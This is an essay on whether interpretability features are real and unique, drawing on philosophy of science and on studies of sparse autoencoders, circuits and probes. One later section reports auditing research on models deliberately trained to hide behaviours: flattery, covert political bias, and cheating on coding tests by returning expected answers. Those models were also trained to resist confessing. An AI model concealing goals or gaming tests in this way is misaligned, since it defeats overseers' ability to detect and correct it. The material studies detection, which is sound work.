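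Real networks also contain steps that treat each coordinate separately. Suppose a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, comes before the readout. It leaves (2, 1) unchanged, so the original version still gives 5. But it turns (−1, 2) into (0, 2), so the rotated version gives 0 × (−3) + 2 × 1 = 2. The rotation now changes the output, so the original axes have a special status.

We can still change the network in two ways without affecting its behaviour. We can swap the two neurons along with their weights or, with ReLU, double the number that goes into a neuron and halve the weight on its output. Neither change mixes one neuron with another, so both seem harmless.

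The residual stream has no such step, so researchers have to find its axes some other way, such as from the statistics of the activations. Suppose two coordinates are independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The possible activations are then the four corners of a square. If we rotate the square by 45 degrees, one coordinate is always zero when the other isn't, so they are no longer independent. Independence therefore picks out the original axes, except for their order and signs. This doesn't work if both coordinates follow the same bell curve, because the cloud of points then looks the same from every angle.

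Independent components analysis searches for such axes. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) proved that it can reduce an unknown rotation to an unknown order and set of signs, with some error. They also tried it on pairs of separately trained models. For two versions of Pythia-160M, the mismatch between activations was 0.219 when the coordinates were only reordered and 0.150 with the best possible rotation. Independent components analysis, which used no information about how the two models corresponded, lowered the mismatch to 0.202, about a quarter of the possible improvement. Most of the rotation therefore remained unresolved in this case.

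### Counting the explanations of one behaviour

XOR takes two inputs and returns "true" when exactly one of them is true. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could count its explanations.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and 85 parts computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value matched the neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all, not counting versions that only swap the labels 0 and 1.

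They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms, one that computes "A or B, but not both" and one that computes "A without B, or B without A". They searched for sets of neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps and tested them with interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Sutter and colleagues needed flexible maps to make several algorithms fit one network, but here sets of the network's own neurons were enough.

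Some of these explanations may be easy to rule out. A part of the network can compute XOR by itself without the whole network relying on it, and removing that part could show this. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria of this kind, which would require an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. They don't show that these criteria would leave only one explanation. Selecting for simplicity did not leave only one in their experiments, and they doubt that a single extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

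Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the counts, at least up to four gates. Lewis would expect this, since each extra task is another condition that an explanation has to meet.

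Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that a network has more than one good explanation. If we want explanations to predict or control the network, having several may do no harm. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. But if we want to understand how this network computes XOR, having 45,543 explanations is a problem.

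Researchers can count the alternative explanations of a model's behaviour within a small group of neurons, although nobody can list all the explanations of a large language model's behaviour. In a demonstration from Cammarata's essay on neurons, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answers "Simba" when the experimenters remove a group of 18 neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated how much of such a group is necessary by testing all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group in smaller models.

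Each question had two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba and then that the killer is Scar. Yavuz ran a model on the first step alone, copied the activations of 12 selected neurons, and put them into its run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, which is "Simba" in this example. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

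The whole group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each worked alone (3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B). This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its original answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. By Lewis's rule, the phrase "the smallest set of neurons that changes the answer" often refers to nothing.

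These subsets needn't be rival explanations, though. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects mostly add up, with each neuron shifting the answer a little further. If any four of eight people can push a car up a hill, no single group of four is "the group that moves the car", but people can still agree on who is pushing. The description fits more than one subset because it sets a threshold. A description of how much each neuron contributes might not have this problem.

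The study is also small, with at most 11 questions per model and no model over 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. But Yavuz cites supporting work by Chen and colleagues (2026), which found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a group of neurons can fit a description without having the content suggested by a name such as "knowledge of capitals." In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also made almost no difference, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The answer depended on a roughly constant signal,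 and Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular city.

### Retraining the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders start training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and compared the resulting dictionaries. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so they paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest overall similarity. They did this once using encoder weights and once using decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so this is a fairly generous standard.

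Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their latents. Dictionaries of about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent. They trained nine dictionaries on Pythia in all, and about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training.

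Many of the latents without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description along these lines predicted its activity well. Its closest available match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Being easy to interpret therefore doesn't indicate that a latent will reappear after retraining.

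The type of autoencoder makes a large difference. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older type, which uses ReLU and a penalty on the coefficients, than with TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent separately, by estimating how often a similar one appears when training starts from another seed. They called a latent stable if this happened at least 95 percent of the time and unstable if it happened at most 5 percent of the time. These are some of their results for the seventh layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in each dictionary:

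| Type of autoencoder | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary trained for several levels of sparsity) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the more stable a dictionary was, the worse it described the activations. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8 percent of the TopK latents were still unstable. But when Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents that reappeared most often across many dictionaries and briefly trained a new dictionary starting from them, it was much more stable and explained almost as much variance.

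The unstable latents also mattered less. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones, because they were active less often. Their automatically generated descriptions were more often about spelling, and 39 percent mentioned a substring, compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region, just as two people can cut the same cake into eight slices without making any cut in the same place. They tested this on 32-dimensional artificial activations made from 100 known directions. Eighty pointed anywhere in the space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the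 time, although the autoencoders found roughly the right region.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one seed likewise lay in nearly the same region as those from another. But this region was far larger than a plane. By one measure, the unstable latents took up about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim to have shown that every unstable latent arises this way, and they leave the search for smaller pieces within the region to future work.

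Even two autoencoders with the same dictionary could disagree about which latents are active. If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, the first two items and the last two can each describe the activation (3, 1) exactly. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that for some dictionaries an equally accurate alternative always exists.

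They then tried to design autoencoders that avoid both problems. Their version allows negative coefficients, so the dictionary doesn't need separate items for opposite directions. It also penalises dictionaries in which items that are active together are far from perpendicular, and it chooses the coefficients in several steps. On artificial data with a known dictionary, two of the new autoencoders agreed on 99.7 percent of the latents that either of them used for an activation, while two standard TopK autoencoders agreed on only 11 percent.

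On real activations from Pythia-160M, agreement was 40 percent with TopK and 63 percent when allowing negative coefficients was the only change, but it fell to 38 percent with all three changes. The version with all three changes reconstructed the activations best, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining difficulty is that training does not reliably reach the best solution. Another possible explanation is that real activations, unlike the artificial ones, do not come from a single sparse dictionary.

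Lewis proposed finding out how people use a theoretical term by seeing how they react to several realisers. By that test, interpretability researchers have not settled on a single use of "feature". Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose activations, not a complete list of the features the model really uses. Barez and colleagues similarly advise calling latents one valid decomposition. On both views, a dictionary can be good without being the only good one, which is close to Carnap's position. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello react more like Lewis. They write that if two autoencoders find different candidate mechanisms, "they surely cannot both be correct", at least if the aim is to uncover the model's true mechanism.

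### Agreement across runs and agreement with a source

Even if every seed produced the same dictionary, that would not show that its latents are the model's real features. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues distinguish two properties. A method has statistical identifiability if repeated training gives the same representation each time, and structural identifiability if that representation is also correct, meaning that it matches some hidden source that produced the data.

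Let f(x) and f′(x) be the lists of numbers that two trained models give for an input x, and let u(x) be the true values of the source. Let h be a harmless change, such as a rotation or a reordering. In slightly simplified notation, the two conditions are

$$\lVert f(x) - h(f'(x)) \rVert \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert h(f(x)) - u(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The first condition must hold, with some harmless change, for any two of the best solutions that training could reach. The second must hold for each of those solutions. The double bars denote distance, and ε is the error we will accept.

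If every run is close to the source, the runs are also close to each other, so the second property implies the first. The reverse is not true, because runs can agree and still be wrong in the same way, like two clocks that are both an hour slow. Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement, because if two runs differ by more than a harmless change, at least one of them doesn't match the source.

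Agreement between runs can easily come from the method rather than the network. A procedure that ignored the network and always returned the coordinate axes would be perfectly stable. In the experiments on GPT-2, the ReLU autoencoders were more stable than the others even though they described the activations less well. Paulo and Belrose also discuss a study that used a public collection of autoencoders to match latents across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. The team at Google DeepMind told them that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, so the matches probably depended partly on the shared seed.

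Stability still suggests that a latent depends on something GPT-2 learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable, but many were stable when they used a trained GPT-2. Stability therefore distinguishes the trained network from the random one, which the usual scores may not do.

Nelson and colleagues need assumptions about the source to infer from agreement that the recovered components are the true ones. Their theorem requires the source's components to be independent and not to follow a bell curve. It also requires the process that turns the source into data to roughly preserve distances, and the autoencoder to reconstruct the data perfectly. In their example, a white square moves from left to right in a picture, and the source is the square's position. Language models are much further from these conditions than this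 example, and sparse autoencoders trained on them always leave some reconstruction error.

It is also unclear what the source should be for a language model. It could be a fact about the text, such as whether a piece of code contains an error, or whatever the model uses to detect errors. In Nelson and colleagues' theory, the source belongs to the process that produced the data, so even a proof that a method recovers the source would not show that a network uses it.

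Stability therefore does not settle what a feature's name refers to. Even if every seed produced a latent almost identical to latent #10, a realist who suspects that GPT-4o uses a curved surface could say that every run had found the same approximation to that surface.

### What a name can stand for

The safest name for a latent is its index number together with the dictionary it comes from. "Item 1,013,764 in the smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained" describes exactly one thing. Lewis's definitions also explain how a latent could get a more descriptive name. If latent #10 fits the description of the toxic persona feature and no other permitted candidate does, it follows from the definition alone that the toxic persona feature is latent #10. Lewis argued that scientific identifications often work this way, without a separate hypothesis that the two are the same. But if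 the only permitted candidates are the items in one dictionary, the name applies only within that dictionary, and a retrained one may contain nothing that fits the description.

A subspace can have a name even if no direction inside it does. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the same plane as (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), so two dictionaries could contain different pairs and still give the same plane. If it is the only plane in which the activations show the day of the week, for example, "the day-of-the-week plane" meets Lewis's condition. Researchers can then test the effect of removing the whole plane, but they can't use its name to make claims about one of its directions unless they add something that picks out that direction. The region that contains GPT-2's unstable latents is a poorer candidate because it takes up more than half of the available dimensions, which seems too large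 to name after a particular concept.

We can also name a whole class of explanations. The pairs 1/2, 2/4 and 3/6 are different, but we can say "a half" without choosing one. Two groups in the village fit the doctor's theory, but only one class contains exactly those two groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar semantics for theoretical terms, in which a sentence is true if it is true on every permitted interpretation, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. "Cleo carries the germ" is then indeterminate. This avoids both Carnap's arbitrary choice and Lewis's conclusion that the name is empty.

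In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an interpretation without first stating what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the behaviour in question, then check whether the activations of a variant of the first network are more like those of the first network or the second. If the two networks share an interpretation, each result should be equally likely, and the score is close to 1. If variants always resemble their own original more, the score is 0.

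The test used networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It covered six interpretations of the task, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, with 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same interpretation scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairing a network that sorts with one that counts gave a score of 0.01. The scores therefore reflected both the exact method and the broader kind of method.

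On the task of working out who received something, pairs of models from the same family averaged 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for Pythia, the two families tested. Pairs from different families averaged 0.13, though a few scored unexpectedly high. This fits earlier studies that found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. But Sun and Toneva also used those circuits to decide which components they could safely change. If a network has many circuits for the same task, as the XOR network did, the result could depend on which one the researchers start with.

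Naming a class is useful only if its members share something besides the behaviour they explain. All the sorting networks sort the list, so anyone who refers to "the sorting method" is making a claim about how they do it. The 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network also form a class, but if all they share is that each computes XOR, we would learn nothing from the name about how the network computes it.

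## Whether a feature claim predicts more than the effects it was built from

Researchers build a feature claim from a limited set of texts and interventions, but they usually want to apply it to new ones. An engineer who monitors latent #10 in GPT-4o hopes it will predict bad behaviour on prompts that Wang and colleagues never tried. At best, their findings make this more likely rather than certain, so the inference is inductive. The proof that a theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same observable consequences covers only deduction, and Hempel pointed out in 1958 that scientists also need theories for induction.

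### Scheffler's example

In the 1960s Israel Scheffler turned Hempel's point into an argument against the Ramsey sentence. In *Ramsification and Inductive Inference*, Raatikainen defends an improved version of the argument and considers the problem insurmountable for anyone who thinks the Ramsey sentence captures a theory's content.

The argument concerns what Hempel called inductive systematization. A theory achieves this if we can inductively infer, but not deduce, a prediction from the theory and some evidence together, and can't inductively infer it from the evidence alone. "Inductively infer" can mean either that the premises raise the prediction's probability or that they make it higher than some threshold above one half.

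Scheffler's theory has one theoretical term, T, and two observation terms, O₁ and O₂:

$$\forall x\,\big[(T(x)\rightarrow O_1(x)) \wedge (T(x)\rightarrow O_2(x))\big]$$

Without the well, the doctor's theory is that everyone who carries the germ gets a fever and a rash. A person with a fever may be a carrier, and carriers get rashes, so a fever seems to make a rash more likely. On a rival theory, carriers get a fever but never a rash, so a fever seems to make a rash less likely.

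The two Ramsey sentences are "there is a property such that everyone who has it gets a fever and a rash" and "there is a property such that everyone who has it gets a fever and no rash". A property that nobody has makes both true, whatever the villagers are like. Both sentences are therefore truths of logic. That makes them logically equivalent, so they can't support opposite predictions from the same evidence, even though the two theories seemed to.

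Scheffler's original version of the argument was flawed. It went from the fever to the germ and from the germ to the rash, which requires two rules. The first is that evidence supports any hypothesis that entails it, and the second is that evidence supporting a hypothesis also supports whatever follows from that hypothesis. Together these rules lead to absurd conclusions. "Ann has a fever and the moon is made of cheese" entails that Ann has a fever, so by the first rule her fever supports it. By the second rule, her fever then supports the claim that the moon is made of cheese. In 1972 Ilkka Niiniluoto repaired the argument by removing the middle step and asking only whether the theory and the fever together support the rash.

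A small calculation, which is not Niiniluoto's, shows that they can. Suppose "the germ" already means a bacterium that the doctor has seen under a microscope. A villager either carries it or doesn't, has a fever or doesn't, and has a rash or doesn't, which makes eight combinations. Let them be equally likely. Four include a fever, and two of those four include a rash. The doctor's theory rules out one of the four, the carrier with a fever but no rash, and the rival theory rules out the carrier with both symptoms. So

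$$P(\text{rash}\mid\text{fever})=\tfrac{1}{2},\qquad P(\text{rash}\mid\text{fever}\wedge\mathrm{Th}_1)=\tfrac{2}{3},\qquad P(\text{rash}\mid\text{fever}\wedge\mathrm{Th}_2)=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

where Th₁ is the doctor's theory and Th₂ the rival's. Adding either Ramsey sentence leaves the probability at one half, because a truth of logic rules out nothing.

The doctor's theory supports a prediction here, and observations can count for or against it. Several of Scheffler's critics argued that it can't support predictions because it has no empirical content, since no observation sentence follows from it except logical truths. But a villager with both symptoms fits the doctor's theory whether or not they carry the germ, and fits the rival theory only if they don't. Each such villager doubles the odds in the doctor's favour, and ten of them, if their cases are independent, multiply the odds by 1,024.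 Raatikainen makes the same point without numbers, arguing that induction from observations can decide between the two theories even though deduction can't.

### What happens if the Carnap sentence has probability 1

Carnap never answered this argument in detail, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers it with his rule that the Carnap sentence has probability 1, which makes a theory and its Ramsey sentence support every prediction equally. In Scheffler's example, however, the Ramsey sentence is a truth of logic, so the Carnap sentence is equivalent to the theory itself. The rule therefore gives the theory probability 1 too, and no evidence could ever count against it. In a separate paper, Raatikainen objects that evidence obviously could count against the theory.

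The Encyclopedia responds that this depends on where "the germ" got its meaning. If the doctor had seen the bacterium first, the Ramsey sentence should include the earlier theory of the bacterium, and it is then no longer a truth of logic. If the word gets its meaning only from the two postulates, "carries the germ" stands for some possibly empty group of people who have both symptoms. In that case it is no surprise that the theory can't fail, but a scientist would be unlikely to propose it.

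In the second case, the probability of a rash given a fever stays at one half with or without the theory, because nobody's chance of a rash can depend on the doctor's inventing a word. (Starting from the eight equally likely combinations and deleting those that conflict with the new convention would give two thirds, but that would wrongly treat the convention as evidence about rashes.) The theory and its Ramsey sentence therefore support the same predictions, but only because the theory no longer makes its earlier prediction either. So Raatikainen is right if people can identify the germ independently, and Carnap is right otherwise.

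Like the germ under the microscope, a latent can be observed directly. Anyone with the autoencoder can calculate how active latent #10 is on the next prompt before deciding what it stands for. The claim that it is active only on villainous speech, and only when the answer is misaligned, therefore has the form of Scheffler's theory but can be tested. If we replace "latent #10" with "some function of the activations", the claim becomes trivially true, because a function that is always zero satisfies it. Carnap can keep the prediction if he treats the latent's formula as part of the observation vocabulary, but not if he lets the variable stand for any function. Shared names also add predictions, as when two findings turn out to concern the same villain feature, but those predictions follow by deduction.

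### Right on every tested input and wrong about the mechanism

A claim can specify its feature exactly, pass every test and still fail on the next input, as a small puzzle about causal abstraction shows. A network has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It copies the first input to an internal unit and then to the output, and ignores the second. The proposed algorithm has one input, which it copies to an internal variable and then to the output. The algorithm's input is then matched with the network's second input, which is the wrong one.

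| Network's inputs | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the two inputs always agree in the data, researchers will see only the first two rows, where the match is perfect. Intervening on the internal unit doesn't expose the error either, because setting the unit to 1 makes the network output 1, and setting the algorithm's variable to 1 makes the algorithm output 1. By the formal definition, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network on these inputs.

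One response is to limit the claim to cases where the two inputs are equal. Its predictions are then correct, but anyone who believed it would still think that the output depends on the second input, which is false of this network even when the inputs are equal.

No finite set of tests can rule out failures like this. For any network, we can describe another that behaves identically on every tested input and differently on a new one, so generalising always requires some assumption about what networks are like. Researchers therefore have reason to state that assumption, and to look for inputs that separate properties which usually occur together, as a great many do in ordinary text.

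### Latents on new data

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a clear case in the open model Gemma-2-9B. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, and an automated description linked one latent to mentions of living rooms. On English sentences the latent scored 0.99. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen sentence with the phrase gets a higher value than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the score dropped to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found the latent was most active on the English and completely inactive on the French.

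The descriptions "detects living rooms" and "detects the English words 'living room'" fitted the original data equally well, but someone who trusted the first would have made a false prediction about French. A latent can also generalise better than we would expect from its label. One latent picked out Italian places and people with a score of 0.989, although its automated description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

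These findings were secondary to the main experiment, which tested whether latents are better than simpler methods at classifying new examples. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on them. The baselines were five kinds of probe trained directly on the activations, from logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to small neural networks.

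Trying many methods and reporting the best test score would favour whichever side had more attempts. So they picked the method that did best on validation data, scored it on separate test data, and checked whether including latent-based probes among the options improved the result. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without those probes. Latents didn't help noticeably when there were few examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, latent-based probes did no better when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed systematically from the training data.

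An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for latents on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues show how an advantage like this can come from extra information instead of from the latents. When every probe read only the last token's activations, latent-based probes beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. This rose to 19.6 percent when the latent-based probes could use activity from the whole text, and fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines could too.

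One result favoured the latents. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences often did not match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the dataset's label for a quarter of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority considerably more often than logistic regression did, even though the researchers had used the faulty labels to find it. The majority can be wrong about grammar, and logistic regression had also revealed mislabelled sentences. Still, this latent apparently tracked something closer to grammar than to the labels.

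Another latent separated human from AI writing with a score of 0.82, but it mostly responded to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts more often ended with a space. This is a real model's version of the puzzle about the two inputs, and here too the researchers could have found the problem with logistic regression.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as one data point, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Even a dictionary of a model's true features might improve probes only slightly, so the poor results are weak evidence that the latents aren't those features. The results are better evidence against the practical claim that knowing the latents lets people predict new cases more accurately. Since every probe in the study takes activations as input, the results don't show whether looking inside a model is better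 than observing its behaviour.

### Finding hidden behaviour with and without internals

Auditing experiments can compare the two. Researchers train a model to have a hidden trait, and investigators try to discover it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues. That success rate alone doesn't show how much any particular tool contributed, and researchers can't repeat an exercise with people who already know the answer.

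Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, look for hidden behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each version had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half had learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents describing it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods. One method produced models that were much harder to audit. The investigator made 16 runs on each model with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a separate model judged any of them correct.

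The investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using only ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without any access to internals. It gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format, and a second AI writes many varied openings. The same technique was no better than chat when the investigator had to write the openings itself, so the gain depended on the second AI as well as the technique. The gain was also concentrated in the models trained on documents, where continuing raw text resembles the original training.

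The tools that used internals had mixed results. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but success stayed at about 34 percent on the corresponding conversation-trained models. On models with the stronger training, investigators did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Steering models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 percent overall, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average for any type of model.

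One exception was a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed active latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. This is the kind of inference Hempel had in mind, because the latents' activity on generic prompts, together with a theory of what they stand for, gave the investigator a reason to look for a behaviour on quite different prompts. But two tools that did not use the model's internals led to success in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, so the prediction could also be reached without the latents.

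In another case, the investigator failed to use relevant evidence from the latents. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". Because of this gap, a low success rate can reflect the investigator's limits as well as the tool's, though investigators misread behavioural evidence too.

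The comparison with the best tools puts the autoencoder at some disadvantage, because it used 50 generic prompts rather than prompts written by a second AI. The comparison with chat is fairer, and it showed a small average benefit from using the internals, which depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in models for a clinical setting. The more readily a model expressed its bias in words, the more often the auditor found it without using internals, with a correlation of 0.79. The pattern was similar with other tools. A high success rate may therefore mainly reflect how openly the models express their biases, which makes it a poor guide to how well the auditor would do on models that don't express them.

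### Whether success shows that features are real

If a feature claim predicts new cases well, scientific realists have an argument for treating that success as evidence that the claim is true. Hilary Putnam held that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. If there were no electrons, it would be an astonishing coincidence that theories of electrons keep making correct predictions.

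Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this argument to neural networks twice, starting with the network itself. A trained network makes accurate predictions about data it wasn't trained on, which they argue would be a miracle if its internal representations didn't correspond at least roughly to things in the world. They conclude that there is something inside the network to explain, and they call the ideal explanation of its behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned, its "ur-explanation".

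In their second step, Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a standard for the explanations that researchers propose. An explanation has to predict the relevant information in the activations at every layer, as well as the outputs, and interventions have to confirm that the activations represent what it says they do. They argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation that met this standard didn't approximately match the ur-explanation. They conclude that people should be realists about features, understood as the variables of a network's computation, and that the ur-explanation is unique. They give one example that may meet the standard, an explanation of a small network that does modular arithmetic (addition on a clock). They acknowledge that other published explanations fit less well, layer by layer.

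The first step is plausible, but a network's overall success is evidence only that something in it tracks the world, not that a given latent does. The latent that responded to full stops, for example, would have looked successful to anyone who tested it only on the original dataset.

The second step depends on how hard the test is to pass by luck. Suppose researchers consider 1,000 explanations, of which 10 are right. All 10 pass the test, and so do about 50 of the wrong ones, or 5 percent. Only about one in six of the explanations that pass is then right. If only one in a thousand wrong explanations passed, about ten of every eleven that pass would be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the significance tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to justify their conclusion.

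Stricter tests can't help when two explanations make the same predictions. By Bayes' theorem, if D is the evidence and E₁ and E₂ are the explanations,

$$\frac{P(E_1\mid D)}{P(E_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid E_1)}{P(D\mid E_2)}$$

If both explanations make the evidence equally likely, the last fraction is 1, and the evidence does not change their relative odds. For the two teams with different dictionaries, every correct prediction about refusals supports the theory with features F and G exactly as much as the theory with H. Their predictive success would be a miracle if both theories were wildly wrong, but it would be unsurprising if nothing in the network made one more accurate than the other.

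Predicting activations as well as outputs rules out some rival interpretations, but perhaps not enough. Méloux and colleagues required each logic gate in their interpretations of the XOR network to match a neuron's activations, and tens of thousands of interpretations still passed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that many of these used only part of the network, or that good explanations compress what they explain, so we should prefer the shortest. But a preference for short explanations affects only the first fraction on the right of the equation, because people hold that preference before seeing the evidence.

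Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the best explanation of a network depends on who wants it and why. Guaranteeing safety requires more precision than steering the model, and anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. This dependence makes it harder to argue from the success of a description to the reality of the particular features it names, though it is consistent with their claim that there is one ur-explanation, since one thing can have many good descriptions. The argument from success works better for what all the successful descriptions have in common, which for the two teams is that the model refuses when a + b is more than 3.
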